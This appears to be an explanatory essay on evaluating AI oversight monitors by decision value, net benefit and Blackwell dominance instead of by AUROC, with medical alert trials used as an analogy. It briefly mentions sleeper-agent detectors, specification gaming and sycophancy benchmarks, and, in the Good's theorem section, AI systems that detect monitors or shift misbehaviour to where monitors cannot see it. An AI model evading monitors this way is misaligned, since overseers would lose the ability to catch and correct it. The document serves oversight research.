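# Evaluating AI monitors by the decisions they improve rather than by classification accuracy

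## What a monitor is for and two ways to score it

An AI monitor is a system that watches another AI system and raises a warning when that system may be misbehaving or failing. Some monitors are language models that read a transcript of the watched system's work. Others are probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) or fixed rules that match particular commands. A monitor may also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. The monitor's score or alarm goes to an overseer, which may be a person, a team or an automated rule. The overseer can block an action, send it to a reviewer, restart the system or let it continue.

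A monitor changes the outcome only by changing what the overseer does. A correct alarm about a dangerous command makes no difference if the overseer ignores it or would have blocked the command anyway. A false alarm can do damage by leading the overseer to stop an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) that was about to succeed.

Researchers can therefore score a monitor in two ways. Classification measures compare its alarms with the truth about each case, and they require only a set of cases with reliable labels. Decision measures compare outcomes with the monitor against outcomes without it. They require a list of the actions open to the overseer, the loss from each action in a good case and in a bad one, and some account of how the overseer responds to alarms. Classification measures are much easier to obtain, and monitoring research mostly reports them.

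### Recall, precision and the base rate

Four counts suffice for the basic measures. Among the bad cases a monitor flags some (true positives, TP) and misses the rest (false negatives, FN). Among the good cases it flags some (false positives, FP) and passes the rest (true negatives, TN). Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

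Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. An overseer looking at an alarm mostly wants to know the precision, which depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad.

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, where a run is one attempt at one task, and 100 of them are bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the bad runs and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so an overseer who opens a flagged run will find nothing wrong about eleven times in twelve. On a test set of the same size in which half the runs are bad, the same monitor, with its recall and false-positive rate unchanged, flags 45,000 bad runs and 500 good ones, so its precision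 is 99%.

### The ROC curve, and two monitors whose curves cross

Most monitors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases recall but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUROC) summarizes the curve as a single number, equal to the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

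Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, depends on where the threshold is set, so a good classifier with a badly chosen threshold can look worse than a poor one. AUROC has the advantage of depending on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It remains a standard headline metric, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses it as the primary metric across five oversight tasks.

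Two invented monitors illustrate what AUROC loses. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Monitor A has a recall of 30% and Monitor B has 60%. At a false-positive rate of 10%, A reaches 95% and B only 75%. If we join each monitor's points with straight lines, from the corner where it flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, the area under A's curve is 0.0015 + 0.05625 + 0.8775, or about 0.935. The area under B's is 0.003 + 0.06075 + 0.7875, or about 0.851. By AUROC, A is clearly the better monitor.

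In the company with 100 bad runs among 100,000, the two monitors would produce these alarms:

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 30 | 999 | 2.9% |
| B | 1% | 60% | 60 | 999 | 5.7% |
| A | 10% | 95% | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| B | 10% | 75% | 75 | 9,990 | 0.7% |

B catches twice as many bad runs as A if the company can tolerate about a thousand false alarms, but A is better if it can tolerate ten thousand. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of 6.4%, where both monitors have a recall of 69%. A's lead in AUROC comes from much higher false-positive rates. Nearly 0.88 of its 0.935 AUROC comes from thresholds that flag more than 10% of good runs, which few overseers of a busy system would ever choose. Below a false-positive rate of 10%, B has slightly more area under its curve than A.

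### Why report recall at low false-positive rates

In an online post titled *PSA*, a researcher from the field of differential privacy (the mathematical study of how much a data release reveals about individuals) asks alignment researchers to report recall at false-positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The researcher also asks them to draw the ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, which expands the region where false alarms are rare.

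The argument comes from the study of privacy attacks, where researchers had been reporting averages such as AUROC. A serious attack might extract a secret with confidence from one person in a thousand and do no better than chance on everyone else. It can have the same AUROC as an attack that is not serious because it does only very slightly better than chance on everybody. Privacy researchers began reporting recall at false-positive rates as low as 0.00001, and in the author's experience published attacks became easier to compare.

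Rare events also matter a great deal in monitoring. *PSA* was prompted by a blog post from the AI company Anthropic on classifiers that detect sleeper agents, which are models that hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appears. Almost all of those classifiers had an AUROC between 97% and 99%. Because the scores were so close to 100%, readers could use the graphs to estimate recall at a 1% false-positive rate but not at 0.1%, so they could not tell whether a new method was an improvement. Someone replied to the post in agreement and supplied the logarithmic plot and the table of recalls.

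This argument works well for comparing detectors, but it has limits. Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure because, in a test set with 1,000 innocent runs, a rate of 0.001 is a single false alarm. Fixing the rate at 1% also assumes a particular trade-off between false alarms and missed bad runs. Someone willing to check ten thousand innocent runs to find 35 more bad ones should look at a different part of the curve.

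Some studies don't report a curve. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 language models for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response was misbehaviour. They report the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate). This gives each monitor only one point on the ROC graph, so readers can't see how it would perform at a stricter threshold.

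The benchmark has 1,505 bad responses, each paired with a benign response to the same task. It covers safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias (where a cue in the prompt pulls the model towards a wrong answer), and specification gaming (where the model exploits a loophole in how the task is scored). Yang and colleagues kept a sycophancy case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. They counted a response as specification gaming only when two experts agreed.

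Across the 22 monitors, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). When the prompt required a monitor to quote evidence for its suspicion, it missed fewer safety violations, but false alarms in that category rose sharply.

Pairing is a sensible way to separate misbehaviour from task difficulty. It also fixes the base rate at one half, so an overseer has to work out how many false alarms the reported rates would produce at the real base rate. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on insecure-code test cases fell from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03. In the company with 100 bad runs among 100,000, those rates would produce 100 true alarms and 2,997 false ones. The same fine-tuned model missed 86% of the bad cases on specification gaming in code. A monitor trained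 on sycophancy examples missed few bad cases in almost every category, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign responses.

### The value of information

Whether 2,997 false alarms are a fair price for 100 true ones is a question about costs, and decision theory has a standard way to put it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, wanted to know how much a business should pay for a sample before it makes a decision, such as whether to accept a shipment of parts. The engineer Ronald Howard worked with the same quantity a few years later in his information value theory. Write $a$ for an action, $\theta$ for the true state (here, whether the run is good or bad), $s$ for the signal and $u(a,\theta)$ for how good the result is. The value of the signal is

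$$V=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)].$$

The first term is the expected result of the best action for each possible signal, averaged over the signals. The second term is the expected result of the best single action chosen without a signal.

Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference the expected value of sample information, and they calculate it from the value of each possible signal. A signal is worth the gain from switching if it leads the decision maker to a better choice, and zero if the original choice remains the best, however much the signal changes beliefs. Subtracting the cost of the sample gives the expected net gain of sampling. They also define the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning the true state exactly. No real source can be worth more than that, so it gives a quick upper limit on what to spend.

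Comparing costs and benefits requires a common unit, but it need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who measures both the benefit of a new drug and the cost of a further trial by the number of patients cured.

To apply the formula to Monitors A and B, suppose that stopping a bad run prevents 100 units of harm and stopping a good run wastes 1 unit. Without a monitor, an overseer does best to stop nothing, since stopping all 100,000 runs would prevent 10,000 units of harm but waste 99,900, so the baseline is zero. A perfect monitor would be worth 10,000 units. Monitor B at its 1% threshold prevents 6,000 units of harm and wastes 999, so it is worth 5,001. Monitor A at the same false-positive rate prevents 3,000 and wastes 999, so it is worth 2,001, and no other threshold would make it worth more.

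The next table repeats the calculation with either one price or the base rate changed. Each monitor runs at its best threshold, shown in brackets as a false-positive rate.

| Bad runs in 100,000 | Harm prevented per bad run stopped | Perfect monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2,001 (1%) | 5,001 (1%) |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 37,510 (10%) | 29,001 (1%) |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 37,550 (10%) | 29,005 (1%) |

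A becomes better than B when harm is five times as serious or bad runs are five times as common. With 100 bad runs, the switch happens at about 257 units of harm per bad run. A has the higher AUROC in all three rows, so choosing by AUROC would pick the wrong monitor in the top row. Choosing by recall at a 1% false-positive rate would pick B every time, which is wrong in the other two rows. Clinical researchers use a similar subtraction called net benefit.

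### Blackwell's comparison

Sometimes one monitor is better than another however the errors are weighted. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this happens, and *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) restates his result. One source of information is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem if and only if adding noise to the first source's output could produce the second's. Statisticians call the noisy version a garbling.

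The alarms of A and B at the 1% threshold are an example. Suppose an overseer keeps about half of B's alarms at random, then flags about one in two hundred of the remaining runs, also at random. The resulting alarm has a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the same as A's. Any overseer who has B's alarm could do this, so no overseer has a reason to prefer A's alarm at that threshold.

With only two states, good and bad, Blackwell's condition can be checked on the ROC graph. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) states that one source dominates another exactly when, for every test based on the weaker source, some test based on the stronger one has no more false alarms and no more misses. This means the dominant monitor's ROC curve is nowhere lower. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) argues that if one curve is at least as high as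 another at every false-positive rate, the lower monitor's output is a garbling of the higher one's, so noise can turn the higher monitor's output into the lower one's. Each curve must be the best an overseer could get from the scores, so that its slope never increases from left to right. Both A's and B's curves meet this requirement.

The ROC curve therefore contains everything about a monitor that matters for decisions with two states. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) notes that it is equivalent to another full description, the Blackwell measure, which is the distribution of posterior probabilities when good and bad cases are equally common. Information is lost only when the curve is replaced with its area. If one monitor's curve is never below another's, its area is at least as large, but a monitor with a larger area can still have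 a lower curve in places, as A and B show. With three or more states that call for different responses (harmless, careless and malicious, say), a single ROC curve is no longer enough to compare monitors.

When two curves cross, neither monitor is a garbling of the other, and no ranking holds for everybody. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) treats this as the correct conclusion rather than a defect in the method, since in medical classification the relative value of two sets of beliefs can change with the treatment threshold. A company choosing between two such monitors therefore needs a base rate and a ratio of costs to determine which is better.

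The results of Yang and colleagues contain both situations. Many of their monitors had more misses and more false alarms than some competitor. If the benchmark's cases resemble the overseer's, such a monitor is never the better choice, however the overseer weighs misses against false alarms. GPT-5-Mini missed little but raised moderately more false alarms, while Grok-4-Fast rarely flagged a benign response. The choice between monitors like these may well depend on how much harm a miss does.

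Blackwell's test can also be limited to particular decisions. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, use a version for an overseer who can only restart an agent or let it continue. They ask which summaries of the agent's progress keep the information needed for that choice. A summary can pass even if it reproduces the rest of the record badly.

### Attainable and realised value

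The formula for $V$ assumes an overseer who uses every signal as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss if the person used the signal optimally, and it allows that people may give AI recommendations too much or too little weight. The attainable value of a monitor is the gain in expected outcome when the overseer makes the best possible use of its output. The realised value is the gain with the overseer's actual behaviour, compared with what the same overseer would have done without the monitor.

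Suppose Monitor A's threshold is fixed at the 10% false-positive rate, where its recall is 95%, and that, as before, stopping a bad run prevents 100 units of harm and stopping a good run wastes 1. An alarm raises the probability that a run is bad from 0.1% to 0.94%, but stopping a run is worthwhile only when that probability exceeds 1 in 101, or 0.99%. The best response is therefore to ignore the alarm, so its attainable value is zero. An overseer who stops every flagged run prevents 9,500 units of harm and wastes 9,990. The realised value is minus 490, so using the monitor this way does net harm even though its AUROC is 0.935.

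Realised value can also exceed attainable value, because the two have different baselines. An overseer who used to stop every run and now stops only those that B flags has gained nearly 95,000 units. Most of that gain comes from dropping a bad policy and has little to do with B.

*RESCUE* (2026) found that robot monitors can score well on detection without a measured gain from acting on their alarms. It evaluated runtime monitors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test condition, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favoured the monitor. It then treated each monitor as a rule for intervening and compared its cost with that of never intervening. None of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost. This does not prove that the monitors did harm, since a verdict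 counted only when the 95% interval excluded the baseline. When the baseline was random alarms at the same rate, 5 of the 15 passed. That test is evidently too easy, because a deliberately inverted decoy also passed it in all four conditions where the researchers tried it.

### Good's theorem and how its conditions fail

Attainable value cannot be negative if the information is free, the source does not react to being observed, and the user reasons correctly. The proof is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

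The proof is short. Let $H_i$ be the possible states, $E_k$ the possible signals and $u_{ij}$ the utility of action $j$ in state $i$. Someone who acts without the signal gets

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}=\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

where the right-hand side merely splits each state according to the signal that would arrive. Someone who waits for the signal can choose a separate action for each one, and gets

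$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, and it is strictly larger unless one action is best for every signal. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates this with taxes. If each American state adopts the tax regime that yields the most income there, the national total is at least as high as under any uniform regime. Similarly, an overseer with a monitor can expect to do at least as well as without one, because she can always ignore it.

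The result holds in expectation, so a particular alarm can still mislead. It also depends on conditions, each of which can fail for a monitor. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without them.

**Cost of information.** Monitors use computing power, delay the watched system and take up reviewers' time. Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the cost of information from its value, so the net gain can be negative even when the information is good. In the first row of the value table, Monitor B stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 5,001 units to run.

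The proof assumes that observing the source does not change the probabilities of good and bad. Ahmed and Salow state the condition as follows: making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of an action depends. A thermometer satisfies this condition, but an AI system may not if it can detect the monitor or if its developers train it against the monitor's score. The system might move its bad behaviour to where the monitor cannot detect it, or monitoring could deter that behaviour. If the source reacts, the proof does not establish whether monitoring helps or harms, so someone has to measure the outcome.

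**Correct reasoning.** The user must know the base rate and apply it, which the overseer who stopped every run flagged by Monitor A did not do. Ahmed and Salow list further failures from earlier work by the economist John Geanakoplos: taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness, wishful thinking, stubbornness and failures of imagination. A user can also count the same evidence twice. If a monitor and a reviewer both react to one alarming phrase in a transcript, their agreement is worth much less than two independent warnings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates the value of an AI signal alone from its joint value with what the person already knows. The joint value is usually the relevant one when AI assists a person.

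Careful reasoning may not be enough either if the observation is imprecise. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position on either side. If it points at 52, the glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open, and two of those three are odd. The glance therefore supports "odd" when the truth is even, and vice versa. Suppose this person can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the position is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without a glance, they would value each bet at 50 cents and sensibly buy neither, but the glance leads them to buy the losing bet every time.

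The example depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. It also fails if the glance leaves the person confident enough in the central position. A monitor that prints a number avoids the problem because the overseer can see which signal arrived. A reviewer's overall impression of a long transcript is perhaps more like the glance at the clock.

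Good's proof also assumes that the user maximises expected utility, and some people's preferences violate this assumption. Many would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Suppose such a person could first learn whether the draw fell in the 89% of cases where both options in a pair pay the same. If it did not, the two pairs offer the same choice, so the person would have to go against one of the original preferences. Ahmed and Salow conclude that this person has a reason to refuse the free information in at least one of the two situations, and they leave open whether the preferences are irrational.

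Even for a user who makes no mistakes, AI advice may lead to worse final decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives AI advice and can then put in effort to gather more information. Advice that is informative, but not precise enough to replace the person's own inquiry, can make that inquiry no longer worth the effort. The person is then better off overall because of the effort saved, but the decision is worse. An employer who cares about the decision and does not bear the effort gets only the worse decision. The paper therefore recommends that evaluations of AI advice record what people look up after receiving it as well as what they choose.

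## Medical alerts: net benefit on paper and the result of a randomised trial

Net benefit comes from clinical research, where statisticians had to decide when a prediction model is worth using in a hospital. Such a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease, and a doctor or patient then decides whether to order a biopsy, start a drug or wait. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) lists the traditional ways to evaluate these models, including AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Researchers also check calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to have the disease.

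None of these measures accounts for what happens to the patient after the prediction. An AUROC of 0.75 may be more than enough when the next step is a blood test but far too low when it is an operation. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* argues that sensitivity (the clinical name for recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) also do not show whether a model would do more good than harm in practice.

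The traditional measures can also disagree. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a comparison of two models that predict the risk of finding prostate cancer at biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had the higher AUROC (0.67 versus 0.61), but its predicted risks were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't weigh a 0.06 advantage in AUROC against a calibration error because the two have no common unit.

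### From a threshold to a formula

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, wanted a method that included the consequences of decisions but needed no data beyond the model's test set. In their method, the user supplies one number, the threshold probability $p_t$, which is the risk at which the user is indifferent between acting and not acting.

The threshold reveals how the user weighs the two kinds of error. *Decision curve analysis revisited* writes $P$ for the profit from treating someone who has the disease and $L$ for the loss from treating someone who does not. At a risk of $p$, treatment gains $pP$ on average and loses $(1-p)L$. The two are equal at the threshold, so

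$$p_t P=(1-p_t)L,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{L}{P}=\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not at 9%, will accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. They consider the harm of an unnecessary biopsy to be one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

Now suppose that the user acts on every alarm in a set of $N$ cases. The average result per case is $(P\cdot TP-L\cdot FP)/N$, a formula that *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces to Peirce. Dividing by $P$ removes the need to know the profit and the loss separately:

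$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Net benefit is measured in prevented harms per case, so a net benefit of 0.005 is equivalent to catching five bad cases per thousand with no false alarms. Missed cases have no separate term in the formula because a missed patient fares the same as they would without the model, but they lower net benefit by reducing $TP$.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives an equivalent formula that shows the base rate. Net benefit is recall times the base rate, minus the false-positive rate times the share of good cases times the odds $p_t/(1-p_t)$. A company can therefore insert its own base rate. If the user would otherwise do nothing, net benefit at the best threshold equals the attainable value from the previous section divided by the harm that one correct stop prevents.

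### Decision curves, and Monitors A and B again

A decision curve plots net benefit against $p_t$. The graph also shows two policies that need no model. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. Acting on everyone catches every bad case but also makes every good case a false positive. Its net benefit is positive when $p_t$ is below the base rate, zero when the two are equal and negative when $p_t$ is above it.

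A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve lies above both lines, including the one for acting on everyone. If a disease is common and the treatment is harmless, a model can have a substantial net benefit and still be worse than treating every patient. Vickers and Elkin tried the method on several models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles. The curves showed the range of thresholds over which a model had any value, and which model was best.

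Suppose that 1% of agent runs are bad. The next table gives the net benefit per run of Monitors A and B at each monitor's two thresholds, first for an overseer who counts a false alarm as 0.02 of a prevented harm ($p_t$ of about 2%), and then for one who counts it as 0.2 ($p_t$ of about 17%).

| Policy | False alarm costs 0.02 | False alarm costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stop every run | −0.0098 | −0.1880 |
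| A at a 1% false-positive rate | 0.0028 | 0.0010 |
| A at a 10% false-positive rate | 0.0075 | −0.0103 |
| B at a 1% false-positive rate | 0.0058 | 0.0040 |
| B at a 10% false-positive rate | 0.0055 | −0.0123 |

When false alarms do little harm, A is better, with a net benefit of 0.0075 against B's 0.0058. Per 1,000 runs, A at its looser threshold catches 9.5 of the 10 bad ones and stops 99 good ones. Stopping those 99 does as much harm as letting two bad runs through. When false alarms do ten times as much harm, B is better, with 0.0040 against A's 0.0010. Stopping the 99 good runs now does as much harm as letting nearly 20 bad runs through, so an overseer who keeps A at its looser threshold would do better with no monitor.

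The decision curves show which policy is best at each value of $p_t$. Below about 0.06%, it is best to stop every run. From there to about 3.8%, monitor A at its looser threshold is best, and from 3.8% to about 38%, monitor B at its stricter threshold is best. Above that, ignoring both monitors is best, since even B's alarms are right only 38% of the time.

This calculation uses the better threshold for each monitor. A standard decision curve instead assumes that the user acts whenever the model's predicted probability exceeds $p_t$, so poor calibration can reduce the net benefit. Calibrated probabilities for Monitor A would be 23% for the runs it flags at the strict threshold, 6.8% for those it flags only at the looser one and 0.06% for the rest. If it reported 20% for the middle group, the order of the runs and the AUROC would not change, but an overseer with a $p_t$ of 17% would now stop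 the middle group too. The net benefit would fall from 0.0010 to −0.0103. A higher AUROC, like the Sunnybrook model's, does not protect against this kind of error.

### Objections to net benefit

One objection is that someone has to choose $p_t$. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the choice as typically subjective and expects it to vary between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* considers the profit and the loss impossible to measure in most applications.

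Supporters can reply that the formula needs only the ratio of the two, and that a curve lets readers look up their own threshold. If one model is best at every threshold that anyone finds reasonable, nobody has to agree on a single threshold. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* shows how researchers pick such a range. Between 0.8% and 3.5% of patients bleed after tonsil surgery, and the researchers chose thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which are above the usual rate of bleeding but below the level at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. Their examples of an intervention are closer observation and drugs that stop bleeding, which surely call for different thresholds, since closer observation carries much less risk.

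A company likewise needs a separate $p_t$ for each action it might take on an AI monitor's alert, such as pausing an agent for two minutes or abandoning a week of its work. The reply also fails when the curves cross inside the reasonable range, as they do for A and B if that range includes 3.8%. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and choosing between A and B by AUROC only hides that judgement.

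A more damaging objection is that the formula counts every true positive as a prevented harm, as if the user always acted on an alarm and never would have acted without one. If overseers ignored half of all alarms at random, the net benefit would halve and the ranking of monitors would stay the same. The formula becomes misleading when an alarm's effect on the overseer's decisions differs between good and bad runs. Suppose A is used at its looser threshold, false alarms carry little weight, and the overseer would have stopped 80% of the flagged bad runs anyway but none of the flagged good ones. The monitor then adds only 0.0019 prevented harms per run, while false alarms subtract 0.00198, so the entire gain of 0.0075 disappears.

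The best defence of net benefit is that it estimates what a rule would achieve if people followed it. That is worth knowing before anyone pays for a trial, but it does not show what the rule will achieve in practice.

The formula also omits the reviewer's time. An analyst can easily correct part of this by subtracting a penalty $c$ for every alarm, true or false. A at its looser threshold raises about 109 alarms per 1,000 runs, and B at its stricter one raises about 16. When false alarms carry little weight, A's lead disappears once $c$ exceeds about 0.019 of the value of a prevented harm. But a fixed penalty per alarm doesn't account for the limited capacity of a team that can open only 20 alarms a day and receives 109.

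### A randomised trial of kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects roughly 15% of hospital patients and is associated with a nearly tenfold increase in hospital deaths. It causes no symptoms, and fewer than half of the patients who have it have it noted in their records. A routine blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, can detect it. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service therefore introduced electronic alerts, without definitive evidence that the alerts helped patients.

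*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested these alerts at four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Between March 2018 and December 2019, the records software enrolled 6,030 adults whose creatinine had risen by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest value of the past week. It randomly assigned each patient to an alert or usual care.

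In the alert group, a box popped up whenever someone authorised to write orders opened the patient's chart. It showed the kidney injury, with options to add it to the patient's list of problems and open a menu of low-risk tests, but gave no advice on treatment. Anyone who responded by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis did not see the box again for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the software logged a "silent" alert that nobody saw, so the researchers knew who would have received one. The ethics boards waived the requirement for patients' consent because they considered the risk minimal.

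This alert did very well by the usual standards of monitoring, with a precision of 99.8%. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have kidney injury, all because of laboratory errors. High precision was to be expected, because the software applied the definition of the disease to the same blood test that doctors use. False alarms therefore have little effect on the net benefit in this trial. Even if each false alarm cancelled out one prevented harm, the net benefit would still be 0.996 per flagged patient.

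Doctors noticed the alerts and changed their behaviour a little. In the first 24 hours, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for an intravenous fluid drip, against 34.8% in the usual-care group. The figures for urine tests were 17.0% and 14.9%. By the end of the stay, kidney injury was on the problem list of 70.0% of patients in the alert group and 63.0% in the usual-care group. The rate of consultations with kidney specialists was nearly the same in both groups.

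The main outcome was worsening of the injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 653 of 3,059 patients with an alert (21.3%) and 622 of 2,971 with usual care (20.9%), a relative risk of 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Wilson and colleagues had decided beforehand that a reduction of a fifth would justify interrupting doctors. The interval excludes any reduction of more than about 7%, which is good evidence that the alerts did not have the benefit they hoped for.

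### The deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals

The average combined worryingly different results from teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which contributed 765 patients, 59 patients in the alert group died within 14 days (15.6%), against 33 in the usual-care group (8.6%). The relative risk of death was 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals it was 0.89 (interval 0.74 to 1.06).

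This result is worth taking seriously for three reasons. The researchers had planned to analyse each hospital separately, and they added a formal test for differences between hospitals to the protocol in May 2018, before the alerts began at either of the hospitals where harm later appeared. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the relative risk of death was lower but still 1.58. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of kidney-injury patients at these hospitals had died within 14 days, the same share as in the usual-care group, so unusually few deaths in that group do not explain the gap.

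The case for doubt is also fairly strong. The researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways. Few of those splits have a natural name, but a P value of 0.003 is still weaker evidence than it looks when the grouping was chosen afterwards. The test for differences in deaths across all six hospitals gave weaker evidence, with a P value of 0.05.

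Total deaths were also nearly equal, at 272 with alerts and 265 without. Subtracting the non-teaching hospitals leaves the teaching hospitals, where 213 of 2,680 patients with alerts died (7.9%), compared with 232 of 2,585 without (9.0%). If the difference at the non-teaching hospitals is taken as evidence that the alert caused deaths, then by the same reasoning it may have prevented some at the teaching hospitals.

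Wilson and colleagues call the result "hypothesis generating" and consider it premature to attribute it to the lack of teaching. They also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which is too strong given that caution. A reasonable reading is that the alert may have done serious harm in some places, but nobody can be confident that it did.

The researchers looked for a mechanism behind the excess risk but did not find one. They first suspected extra fluid, which can overload the heart and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not change the result. Neither did accounting for drug exposure, the seniority of the people who received the alert, or the number of competing alerts. *A Trial of a "Kidney Action Team" for Hospitalized Patients* (Wilson, 2025), a set of lecture slides, reports that each factor could explain less than 3% of the excess risk.

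Three possible explanations remain, all speculative. The alert may have distracted doctors from something more important. Large teaching hospitals may have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch errors made in a hasty reaction to an alert. Or doctors may have felt obliged to act, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit if they didn't.

The net benefit formula would not capture any of the three, because its only term for harm is false positives. There were 11 false positives in the whole trial, and 26 more deaths with alerts than without at these two hospitals, so if the harm was real, correct alerts caused most of it. Good's theorem does not rule out such harm, because it assumes that information is free, and an alert uses up a doctor's attention.

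The trial's safety checks could not have caught the problem early. An independent board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not analyse each hospital separately.

### What later trials found

An obvious way to improve an alert is to have it tell doctors what to do. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) enrolled 5,060 patients at four hospitals who had kidney injury and an order for a drug that may damage the kidneys: certain painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert advised the doctor to stop the drug.

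*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, where doctors received phone messages with general advice on fluids, harmful drugs and dialysis. The researchers randomised 4,536 patients but analysed only 2,208, because the system had enrolled many who did not qualify. Excluding patients after randomisation weakens the comparison somewhat.

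In *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024) replaced the automatic message with advice from human experts. A physician and a pharmacist reviewed each of 4,003 patients and wrote individual recommendations within an hour of detection. The researchers then randomised whether each patient's doctors received the recommendations.

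| Trial | Change in care, alert against usual care | Outcome, alert against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues (2021) | Fluid drip ordered: 38.4% v 34.8% | Worsening, dialysis or death: 21.3% v 20.9% |
| Wilson and colleagues (2023) | Drug stopped: 61.1% v 55.9% | Worsening, dialysis or death: 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Li and colleagues | New intravenous fluids: 82.6% v 61.8% | Death in hospital: 19.9% v 17.7% |
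| Aklilu and colleagues | Recommendations carried out: 33.8% v 24.3% | Worsening, dialysis or death: 19.8% v 18.4% |

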